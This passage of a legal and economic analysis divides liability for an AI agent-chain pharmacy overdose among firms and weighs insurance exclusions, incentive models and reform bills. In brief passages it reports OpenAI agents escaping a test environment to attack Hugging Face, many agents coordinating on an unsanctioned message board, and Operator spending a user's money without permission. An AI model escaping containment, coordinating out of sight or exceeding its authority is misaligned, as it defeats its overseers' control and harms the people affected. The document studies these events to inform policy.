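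Platforms are removing some of this doubt in advance. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, now treats third-party tools that a customer enables, whether or not they use AI, as the customer's authorised users, and their actions bind the customer. A pharmacy that had signed such a clause could not easily deny that its orchestrator accepted a supplier's terms on that platform.

If the dosing provider's terms are binding and cap its liability at $100, the pharmacy or the seller may recover only $100 from it. In the worked case, this costs them up to $49,900 of the $50,000 the provider could have paid. The patient, who did not accept the terms, can still collect the full $50,000 directly from the provider. The solvent firms would therefore benefit if the patient collected from the provider first.

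### Limits on indemnities in construction

Construction has had the same problem for much longer. A main contractor can often make a scaffolding firm promise to pay for every accident on the site, including those the main contractor caused. Many states have responded with anti-indemnity statutes. New York's statute voids any construction indemnity that covers the protected party's own negligence, even when that negligence was only part of the cause. Texas has a similar rule for many construction contracts, with an exception for injuries to the indemnifying firm's own workers. California also restricts such clauses, to a degree that depends on the type of contract.

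These statutes don't apply to software. Under a rule like New York's, the seller could agree to cover claims caused by its own orchestrator, but not the developer's 10%. Such a statute would not change liability caps, so the pharmacy would still be left with its $6,000.

### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurance often determines whether these shares can be collected. If the dosing provider had held a $200,000 policy that covered the accident, there would have been no shortfall to divide. But since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard forms, drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

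Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from policies that cover harm from a firm's products. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The seller's orchestrator fits the definition, and so does a dosing agent that runs on an AI model, even if its response is a single digit. Form CG 40 47 does the same for general liability policies and also excludes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The same office's CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect the patient's claim.

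The generative AI exclusion forms from ISO, a Verisk subsidiary, are optional, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. But a lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal that insurers increasingly ask state regulators to let them use the forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a firm's main policy runs out, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. A firm may therefore have cover for small AI losses but not for a large one.

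A pharmacy probably has separate professional liability cover for dispensing errors, so the general liability exclusion may matter less to it. But *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, reports research by the broker Willis that found professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from policies that didn't mention AI to ones that either cover it expressly or exclude it completely. The seller is at greater risk of having no cover. Its technology policy may pay for software errors but often excludes bodily injury, and its general and product policies may now exclude AI, so the patient's injury could fall outside all of them.

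John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers profit from selling cover, but his warning fits the wording of the policy forms. If the AI misread a number and the pharmacy switched off the check, the insurer will argue that the injury arose out of the AI, and the pharmacy will argue that it arose out of a staffing decision. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, but many read "arising out of" broadly.

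Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI:

- The specialist insurer HSB offers AI liability insurance to small and midsize businesses, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*.
- Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover with the backing of Lloyd's of London, and has the customer's system independently certified.
- AIUC, a start-up, combines insurance with a technical standard and independent audits that try to make agents fail, and the safety of the system affects the price, as Fortune (2025) reported.
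- Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor all of a firm's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Such policies cover a known firm with a known system. Auditing the orchestrator alone might not reveal how it handles a bare number from an agent it has never used. Insurers also lack much of what they need to price these risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists eight things they would have to build, including incident data, standards and ways to handle claims.

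Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect courts and legislators to consider whether insurance is available when they decide what liability is reasonable. This can become circular when insurers leave a market partly because they don't know how courts will rule, and courts then limit liability because firms cannot buy insurance. The victims are left to bear the loss.

In the pharmacy case, an exclusion in the seller's insurance policy could matter more than the dosing provider's lack of money. If the seller's insurer refuses to pay and the seller has no other money, the patient collects only $450,000 under several liability. Under joint liability, with the unpaid amount spread among the firms that can pay, the patient collects everything. The pharmacy then pays $712,500, and the developer, with 10% of the fault, pays $237,500.

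## Do these rules give each firm a reason to make its part safer?

Rules for dividing a loss also affect how often losses occur, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists usually assume that a firm takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. On that assumption, a firm would buy a $6,000-a-year safeguard that cut its expected damages by $10,000 a year, but not one that cut them by only $5,000, even if it would save victims much more.

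Negligence law uses a similar comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi (2003), in *The Economics of Tort Law*, note that later work refined this formula by comparing what one more step of care costs with what it saves.

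The comparison is more complicated when several firms can each reduce the risk. Friedman (2018) notes in *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* that economists call this a team production problem.

### Two precautions and what they save

Suppose the pharmacist's check stays off, and the chance of an overdose that costs a patient $1,000,000 is 4% a year. The dosing provider can spend $6,000 a year to label its units, and the orchestrator's seller can spend $8,000 a year to make its software check for units. Either step alone cuts the risk to 2%, and both together cut it to 1%. These figures are invented, but they are enough to compare the rules.

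| Precautions | Yearly chance of an overdose | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Labels only | 2% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| Check only | 2% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $14,000 | $24,000 |

Taking both precautions costs least overall. Either one alone saves $20,000. Adding the other saves only $10,000 more, because the two catch some of the same errors, but each costs less than $10,000.

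If one precaution alone cut the risk to 1%, paying for the other would waste money. The best choice would then be labels without the check, at $16,000 a year, and the law would only have to make the dosing provider bear the loss, since it can prevent the loss most cheaply. Real handoffs probably lie between these cases. An orchestrator deals with many agents, some of which will never label their units, so its check remains useful even if this dosing provider is careful.

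### Strict liability in equal shares

Suppose a rule makes the pharmacy, the seller, the dosing provider and the model developer each pay a quarter of the damages for every overdose, however careful they were. With no precautions, each expects to pay $10,000 a year. If the dosing provider labels its units, expected harm falls by $20,000, but its bill falls by only $5,000, and the labels cost $6,000. The seller would have to spend $8,000 to save the same $5,000. If one of these two firms has already acted, the other would save only $2,500 by acting too. So neither firm acts, and harm and precautions together cost $40,000 a year instead of the $24,000 they would cost if both firms acted.

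Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free riding in groups that share what they produce. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains Holmstrom's theorem by noting that a member who shirks keeps the whole benefit of working less, while everyone shares the resulting loss. If the members care only about expected money and divide the whole output among themselves, no division leads all of them to make the right effort.

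The same is true of the pharmacy's chain. With the seller's check in place, the labels save $10,000, so the dosing provider will pay $6,000 for them only if it bears more than 60% of the loss. By the same reasoning, the seller will pay for its check only if it bears more than 80%. The two shares add up to more than 140% of the loss, so no division of a single loss can make both firms act.

Adding firms makes this worse:

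| Firms sharing the loss equally | Who acts | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One firm that owns both agents | It takes both precautions | $24,000 |
| Two | One of the two firms | $26,000 or $28,000 |
| Three | Only the dosing provider | $26,000 |
| Four | Nobody | $40,000 |

Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring the shares to add up to the whole. In a liability case, the firms together would have to pay more than the victim lost. According to Kornhauser and Revesz's *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), Miceli and Segerson proposed such a rule in 1991, under which each firm pays for the extra damage it caused. Tort law does not normally let victims recover more than their loss.

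### Negligence with perfect proof

Under negligence, a firm avoids all liability by taking its precaution. Suppose a court can always tell which firms took their precautions and which overdoses those precautions would have prevented. If the seller checks for units but the dosing provider doesn't label them, the risk is 2% instead of 1%, and only the dosing provider is careless. It would owe $10,000 a year for the extra accidents, so it pays the $6,000 for labels. If the dosing provider labels units, the seller likewise spends $8,000 on checking for them to avoid owing $10,000.

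The two firms won't both stay careless in the hope that the other pays most of the damages. If they did, they would together owe $30,000 a year, which is the $40,000 of expected harm minus the $10,000 that would remain if both were careful. The dosing provider would stay careless only if its share were below $6,000, and the seller only if its share were below $8,000, but both shares can't be that small if they add up to $30,000. At least one firm therefore takes care, and then the other has a reason to do so too.

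This argument works however the court divides the damages. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, used it to defend the old rule under which a firm that had paid the victim could not claim contribution from the others. A US Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982), quotes their conclusion that "a rule of no contribution deters negligence as effectively as one of contribution".

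Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that some of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. In a later survey, they describe one problem with several liability, using the example of two firms that dump waste at the same site. If one firm dumps too much and pays only in proportion to its waste, no one pays the part attributed to the careful firm, so the careless firm doesn't pay for all the harm it caused. In the pharmacy example, a court that attributed half of the extra harm to the careful seller would charge the dosing provider $5,000, which is less than the labels cost. This should not happen where juries divide damages by fault, because a careful firm is not at fault.

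But in the pharmacy case a third firm, the pharmacy, was careless. If the pharmacy leaves its check off and a jury splits the fault equally between it and the dosing provider, a missing label again costs the dosing provider only $5,000 a year, assuming the seller checks. The dosing provider then saves money by leaving the units off. With perfect proof, the pharmacy would have had a reason to keep its check on, but firms misjudge risks, and one firm's mistake weakens the next firm's incentive to take care.

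### When a lapse is hard to prove

Let *q* be the chance that the patient proves a firm's lapse and recovers damages for it. If the seller checks for units, a missing label now costs the dosing provider an average of *q* × $10,000 a year. Paying $6,000 for labels is worthwhile for the provider only if *q* is above 0.6. Paying $8,000 for the check is worthwhile for the seller only if *q* is above 0.8.

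Below those levels, one firm may still act if it expects the other not to, because its precaution then prevents twice as many overdoses. If two careless firms split the damages evenly when the patient proves both lapses, the outcomes are:

| Chance of proving a lapse | Who acts | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Both firms | $24,000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Only the dosing provider | $26,000 |
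| 0.3 to 0.6 | At most one firm | $26,000 to $40,000 |
| Below 0.3 | Neither firm | $40,000 |

So moderately unreliable proof weakens the incentive only a little here, but very unreliable proof removes it. *q* is easy to overestimate because several things must all go right for the patient. If there is a 90% chance that the patient sues, an 80% chance that the records survive and an 80% chance that the expert convinces the jury, *q* is about 0.58, and the two firms no longer both act. The best automated method found the faulty step in barely half of a set of natural failures.

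The patient could not win with general statistics alone. With the seller's check in place, the missing label raises the risk from 1% to 2%, so the label would have prevented exactly half of the overdoses that occur without it, which is just short of "more likely than not". A court with no other evidence would always rule for the dosing provider, so adding the label would not save the provider any money in damages.

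Courts sometimes make the opposite mistake and charge a careless firm for harm that its precaution would not have stopped. If juries charged it for every overdose, a lapse would cost it *q* × $20,000 when the other firm was careful, and the thresholds would fall to 0.3 for the dosing provider and 0.4 for the seller. Overcharging can therefore make up for the times careless firms escape liability, although a court has no reliable way of matching the overcharge to those escapes.

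Firms that build AI agents will also usually know more than the court, because they have their own test results and logs. Golding found that Landes and Posner's conclusion about contribution holds if the firms and the court have equivalent information, even if that information is imperfect. When the firms know more, a rule that lets the court adjust each firm's share can do better than one without contribution.

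### When the dosing provider cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a firm with $30,000 of assets, which treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. The dosing provider has $50,000. If the seller checks for units, a missing label adds one percentage point to the risk, so omitting labels costs the provider an expected $500 a year (1% of $50,000), even if the patient always proves the lapse. The provider will not spend $6,000 on labels to avoid that. Labels would be worth buying only if its assets exceeded $600,000.

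Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care frees a firm from liability completely under negligence but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. The advantage is largest if a careless firm has to pay for every overdose. Labels would then be worth the money to the dosing provider once it had only $300,000.

Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. For the dosing provider, 95% of the premium on a $1,000,000 policy would cover losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. According to Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, requiring a firm to insure improves its care only if the insurer can observe that care. In the dosing provider's case, an insurer could easily observe a missing unit.

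Another solution is to make a richer firm answer for the poorer one. *The Cost of Delegated Control* (Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi, 2002) treats vicarious liability, secondary liability and compulsory insurance as ways for the law to control firms that cannot pay or have disappeared. Each gives another party a reason to supervise the firm.

If the seller has to answer for the dosing provider, it bears the $950,000 that the provider can't pay. A missing label then costs the seller 1% of that amount, or $9,500 a year. The seller could pay the provider $6,000 for labels and still have up to $3,500 for vetting. Setting the orchestrator to reject any agent that does not declare its units would probably be cheaper, since the seller could write that rule once and apply it to every provider.

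*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) reaches a similar result for a principal that hires an agent to prevent accidents. If both firms could always pay their penalties, it would not matter which one the law penalized, since their contract could shift the cost between them. If the agent may run out of money, every dollar of penalty moved from the principal to the agent reduces the agent's effort, so a regulator that wants to minimize accidents should penalize only the principal. Pommey also cites evidence from 1990 that large firms deliberately use small firms with few assets to supply inputs that are risky to make.

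Pommey's principal can offer its agent a contract that rewards it for avoiding accidents. A seller whose orchestrator finds a dosing agent at run time has no such contract, but it can get part of this effect by refusing to use an agent again after an error. According to *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of the research, making a principal liable is unlikely to reduce accidents if the principal cannot monitor its agent, and may even increase them by reducing what a careless agent expects to pay. The possible increase hardly matters here because the dosing provider has so little at stake.

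Kornhauser and Revesz found another risk, which they call a "domino" effect. Under joint liability, a solvent firm that must cover a bankrupt partner's share may face a total bill so large that it behaves as if it were bankrupt too. This can't happen in the pharmacy calculation, because the loss is always $1,000,000 and precautions change only its probability. It could happen with a coding agent whose supplier can limit how much data one mistake destroys. Once the expected bill exceeds everything the supplier owns, the supplier has no financial reason to stop the damage from growing.

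### Incentives under the existing doctrines

If the seller appointed the dosing provider, the law on legal subagents sensibly gives the seller the incentive to make that part safer, because the seller answers to the pharmacy for a provider that it can screen and that may not be able to pay. But a contract can undo this. Suppose the patient collects from the pharmacy and the seller's $6,000 cap applies. A missing label then costs the seller only $60 a year and the pharmacy $9,440. Because the seller wrote the selection rules, the pharmacy would have to demand a better rule from the seller or restrict the orchestrator to approved agents.

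The seller can also avoid this liability by having the pharmacy run the orchestrator. On the tool view, the dosing provider then answers for its own carelessness, with only $500 a year at stake.

Under the contractor rule, the seller has no stake in whether the dosing provider labels its units. The seller would still add its own check, because without labels, leaving out the check would cost $20,000 a year. The total cost would be $28,000, or $4,000 more than necessary. The extra cost would be much larger for a mistake that only the dosing provider can prevent, such as a wrong formula. Suppose such a mistake had the same 4% chance of causing a $1,000,000 injury, and a $6,000 test halved that risk. The test would save $20,000 a year, but the dosing provider would save only $1,000.

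The exceptions to the rule provide some of the missing incentive. A hirer that owes the patient a non-delegable duty has the same $9,500 at stake as any other firm that answers for the dosing provider. Liability for careless selection gives the hirer a reason to vet the contractor, but only for competence, and a competent contractor may still be unable to pay for its mistakes. Kraakman's survey suggests that a contractor's assets should matter more than they do. Several economists agree that the more the harm an agent might do exceeds its assets, the stronger the case for holding the hirer liable.

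The exception for retained control can discourage supervision. If a firm is liable when it dictates part of the dosing agent's method but not when it leaves the method alone, some firms will leave it alone even when they know how to make it safer. This is another reason courts shouldn't count checking results as control.

The component-parts doctrine works better here than one might expect. Suppose the dosing agent counts as a sound part and the seller, as assembler, is liable for every overdose. The seller pays $40,000 a year if it does nothing and $28,000 if it adds its own check. If it also buys labels from the dosing provider, it pays $24,000, including $6,000 for the labels. Because the seller bears the whole loss, it has a reason to get both the check and the labels. A single owner of both agents would do the same, which supports the doctrine's policy of holding the assembler liable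 first.

But holding the assembler liable works only if it is solvent, can obtain the labels and knows that it is the assembler. If the seller, the pharmacy and a marketplace all shaped the selection, each may expect to pay only part of the loss and so have less reason to prevent it. A court could also treat the unlabelled dose as a defect and hold the dosing provider liable, but a provider with only $50,000 in assets would still have no reason to pay for labels.

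California's AB 316 stops a careless firm from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, which works like an increase in *q*. Suppose that defence would otherwise succeed one time in four. A lapse would then cost $7,500 a year instead of $10,000, so the dosing provider would label its units, but the seller would not add its check unless the defence were removed. The real effect is probably smaller, since the defence was already weak. AB 316 also doesn't help a patient who can't work out which firm was careless, or whose defendant has no money.

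The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, but a manufacturer is liable only if its product is defective, which avoids some of the problems of equal shares. If labelling its units means the dosing agent is not defective, the dosing provider pays nothing, like a careful firm under negligence. The Directive's presumptions of defect and causation also make a firm's failure easier to prove.

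### What the calculation leaves out

The numbers are based on the assumption that victims can and will claim their whole loss. But many harms from AI agents are purely financial, and victims often cannot recover such losses in negligence. Other harms are too small to sue over. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. If an agent did that to 100,000 people, they would lose more than $3 million, but hardly any would sue.

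*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) raises the same concern with an economic model of agents that act inside users' online accounts. In the model, the firm that provides the agent gets only part of the benefit of reducing a risk, because some of the harm would fall on the platform or on outsiders. It therefore spends too little on safety when users are free to delegate to any agent.

Reputation can make up for some of this. A dosing provider with $50,000 might still label its units if it expected to lose $6,000 of business a year by leaving the labels off. But customers have to know whose agent was at fault, the same fact the patient has trouble proving. Reputation may work better where orchestrators keep records of past errors and use them to choose agents, and worse where a provider can escape a bad record by offering the same agent under a new name.

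Contracts could in principle solve the problem of equal shares. The four firms would together save $16,000 a year with both precautions in place, so they could agree to pay for them jointly. Firms that build a system in advance can make such an agreement, but firms that an orchestrator brings together for a few seconds usually can't. Selection rules and standard terms can partly replace negotiation, for instance by requiring every dosing agent to declare its units.

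Regulation does not depend on proof after an accident or on a firm's assets. A rule that every dose must have a unit works even against a provider with no money, if it is enforced. The regulator must also know which precautions are worth requiring, which is easier for units of measurement than for newer risks.

Negligence also gives firms no reason to limit how widely they deploy an agent. Even with both precautions in place, there is a 1% chance of an overdose, and the patient bears that expected loss of $10,000 a year because nobody was careless. If the seller supplies 100 similar pharmacies, patients bear an expected $1,000,000 a year and the seller still owes nothing. Strict liability would make the seller pay for the expected harm at each additional pharmacy. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi explain that courts find it hard to set a proper limit on how often a firm does something risky, so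 negligence law mostly judges how carefully the firm does it. This limitation matters more for software than for drivers, because a firm can run another thousand copies of an agent without hiring anyone.

Finally, liability can discourage a firm from monitoring its agents or disclosing what it finds. Kraakman describes both problems. Monitoring helps a firm prevent wrongdoing but also creates evidence against it, so the firm may monitor too little. A firm that pays only if someone proves its employee was careless has a reason to withhold what its monitoring found. Kraakman notes that a natural solution is to make the firm liable for failing to take reasonable steps to monitor.

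The same problem arises with logs. Suppose the dosing provider labels its units, and a patient has a 90% chance of proving that the seller failed to check them if the seller keeps detailed logs, but only a 50% chance if it doesn't. Leaving out the check costs the seller $9,000 a year with logs, so it pays $8,000 for the check, but only $5,000 a year without them. A seller that is free to choose will therefore keep no logs and leave out the check, which saves it $3,000 a year.

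## Would the proposed reforms give better incentives?

Under the present rules, a seller can save money by keeping no logs, and a supplier with few assets has little to lose from an accident. Most proposals try to fix this by changing who pays. Some would make the developer liable, others the firm that runs the orchestrator, and a few would let a court decide after studying what happened. A rule will make accidents rarer if the firm it makes liable can reduce the risk and has the money to pay. The rule should also leave firms better off if they keep records than if they don't.

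### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

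Existing law has advantages. Courts can apply it to any kind of accident, and nobody has to know in advance which precautions matter. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

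Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Negligence law leaves a similar gap if every firm took reasonable care. Switching off the pharmacist's check was probably careless, so the pharmacy's patient isn't in that gap, but the patient still has to find the evidence and a defendant who can pay.

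Bessent's principle is good, but current law doesn't put it into practice. The orchestrator's creators are liable only if the patient proves carelessness or a defect, and their contracts may pass most of the loss to the pharmacy. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm, but this warning gives victims no claim for damages. Anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to support at least some of the reforms.

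### Making the developer pay

Much of the pressure on Congress came from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents took part and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI ran all these agents, so nobody had to work out which company's agent was to blame. The bills in Congress suit accidents involving one firm's agents better than accidents between firms.

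States could also adopt the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | The developer; a deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused the system | Harm from a defective AI system | In the Senate since September 2025 |
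| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and users | Hacking by AI agents | In the Senate since about 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, even careful ones | Harm that their AI causes | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The developer as manufacturer, jointly with distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | Text for states to adopt |

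Any federal bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That would end the argument over whether the patient can bring a product liability claim. The bill also includes a version of the malfunction doctrine, which would let a court infer a design defect without evidence of a specific one, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue in federal court, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

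An orchestrator is an AI system, so its seller would presumably count as a developer. The bill would then sensibly put the loss on the firm that wrote the selection rules. But the pharmacy, as a deployer, would be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, and the bill lets deployers out of the case when the developer can pay. Unless switching off the pharmacist's check counts as a substantial modification, the bill itself gives the pharmacy no reason to keep the check on. That incentive would have to come from ordinary negligence law.

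The Hawley and Murphy bill covers much less. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. It would make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by their agents. The press coverage is less clear about the standard of care. Hawley spoke of reckless design and reckless deployment, while Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, so the bill's wording will matter a good deal. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators argue that liability would give firms more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The bill would not help the patient in the pharmacy case, because that case involved no hacking.

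Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes furthest on fault, since developers would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Strict liability would give a model developer a reason to charge more for risky uses or refuse customers who have no safeguards, but the developer still could not test every handoff between systems it has never seen. If the final text treats the builder of an agent as a developer, the rule would also reach the orchestrator's seller, who can do something about units.

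The Future of Life Institute's bill is the most detailed proposal. It treats a frontier model (a highly capable general-purpose model) as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer can avoid liability as manufacturer only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering and ordinary configuration don't count as alterations, nor do changes the developer should have known its release would enable. The orchestrator's seller probably made only these kinds of changes, so the model's developer would remain the manufacturer.

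The patient would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts would consider how the developer tested it, what safety protocols it had, and whether a person could realistically have stepped in to prevent the harm. As under existing law, a court might instead find the fault in the seller's rules. The bill would then not apply, and the patient would have only the ordinary law to rely on.

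If the court found a defect, any firm in the chain whose conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause would owe the patient the whole loss. The bill also voids promises to indemnify the developer and terms that limit claims under the Act, which seem to include caps on contribution claims. If so, the pharmacy that bore $825,250 because of the seller's $6,000 cap would bear only $356,250.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its summary of the case for the bill, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that can hardly test or fix the model. The standard terms fit that description. But the bill counts anyone who uses a frontier model as a deployer, so a small pharmacy might have to pay a patient for a flaw it could not have detected and then try to recover the money from the developer.

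Two other federal proposals could cut back these reforms. The RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some state-law claims when a "learned professional" uses their product at work, according to the text on congress.wiki. A seller that kept a pharmacist involved would then have less reason to build in its own check for units. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It might therefore override the Future of Life Institute's bill in a state that had adopted it.

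### Records at every handoff

Srinivasan would require firms to record, at every handoff, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it returned and who built it. In the pharmacy case, the record would contain the orchestrator's request, the bare "5" and the dosing provider's name. Sellers could also no longer choose to keep no logs.

A record is of little use if nobody knows which firm is behind the agent it names, so Srinivasan also wants a standard way to verify an agent's identity. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, is a step towards this. Under an earlier draft, the FTC would set up a registry for sellers of agent software, where people could look up who owns an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The patient could use a registry to find out whom to sue,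 but it would not ensure that the firm has money to pay damages.

A duty to keep records also needs a penalty. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. The Future of Life Institute's bill has a narrower version, which requires developers to keep test results, logs of model behaviour and incident reports for six years, and lets a court draw an adverse inference if they can't produce them. The duty covers only developers of frontier models, so it would not oblige the orchestrator's seller or the dosing provider to keep anything.

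### Making the orchestrator's firm pay

Srinivasan also asks legislators to decide who pays when agents from several firms combine without any person choosing the combination. One option is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. The patient would then not need to work out which agent went wrong. The developer, which is much better placed to explain the overdose, would have to do so.

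Srinivasan doesn't specify what would rebut the presumption, and the incentives depend heavily on this. If the seller could avoid liability by pointing to the missing unit, the patient would be left with a claim against a dosing provider that has $50,000. A better rule would let the seller avoid liability only by proving from its records that it took care.

The earlier figures for logs illustrate the effect this would have. As before, the dosing provider labels its units, and a patient can prove a missing check 90% of the time with the seller's logs and 50% of the time without them.

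| What the seller does | Yearly cost under negligence | Yearly cost under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Checks units and keeps logs | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Checks units, keeps no logs | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| No check, keeps logs | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| No check, no logs | $5,000 | $20,000 |

Under the presumption, the seller's cheapest option is to run the check and keep logs, rather than do neither. Logs are worth up to $10,000 a year to a careful seller because they are its only way of avoiding liability. The result would also hold under a less generous version of the rule, because leaving out the check would still cost the seller $10,000 if a court charged it only for the half of the overdoses that the check would have prevented.

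However, a seller that has proved it was careful owes nothing, so it has no reason to make the dosing provider more careful. The provider still won't pay for labels, and the patient bears any loss the provider can't cover.

Tomašev and colleagues propose closing this gap with a "liability firebreak". Contracts would set in advance a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. In practice, the firm behind the agent would take on the liability. Irreversible tasks would need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones.

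If the orchestrator's seller takes on the liability, it bears the whole loss, so it has a reason to add its own check and to pay the dosing provider for labels. Harm and precautions together cost $24,000 a year, compared with $28,000 under the presumption, where only the seller takes care. The pharmacy can recover from the seller what it pays the patient, without having to find the dosing provider.

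If the orchestrator stops to ask for approval instead, the result depends on what it asks. The pharmacist would probably have caught the mistake if asked to approve dispensing 5 ml, but a request to use a particular dosing agent includes nothing about units. The pause should therefore come before the irreversible step, not only when the orchestrator hands over the work. If requests are frequent, though, people start to approve them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this, and also about placing people in a chain merely to absorb liability. A seller that doesn't want to insure its customers could use approval requests in that way.

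Their scheme also rests on contracts. If A delegates to B and B to C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B seeks recourse from C. The patient has no contract with the seller or the dosing provider, so a firebreak would mainly protect the pharmacy, and only if the seller offered one. The usual standard terms instead cap what the seller owes. A legislature could make the firebreak compulsory for some tasks, such as medical orders. Tomašev and colleagues already favour mandatory verification for certain tasks, including those involving health data, because agents that compete on price and speed may otherwise skip it.

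A firebreak is worth no more than the assets of the firm that promises it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent post a stake in escrow before it starts work. The stake would have to exceed $600,000 to make labels worthwhile for the dosing provider. If capital costs 5% a year, tying up that much would cost $30,000 a year, five times the cost of the labels. Requiring every dose to have a unit would be much cheaper. Insurance would tie up less capital, but insurers can now exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies.

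### Following the task to the point where it went wrong

Yao would not choose a payer in advance. A court would use the log to find the step that did the harm, and ask:

- whether a person had set a goal
- whether a chain of logged sub-goals or tool calls connects the goal to that step
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation

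If the step served the user's goal, as the Davos sponsorship did, Yao places liability first on the firms behind the agent. If the agent pursued an aim nobody gave it, the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect.

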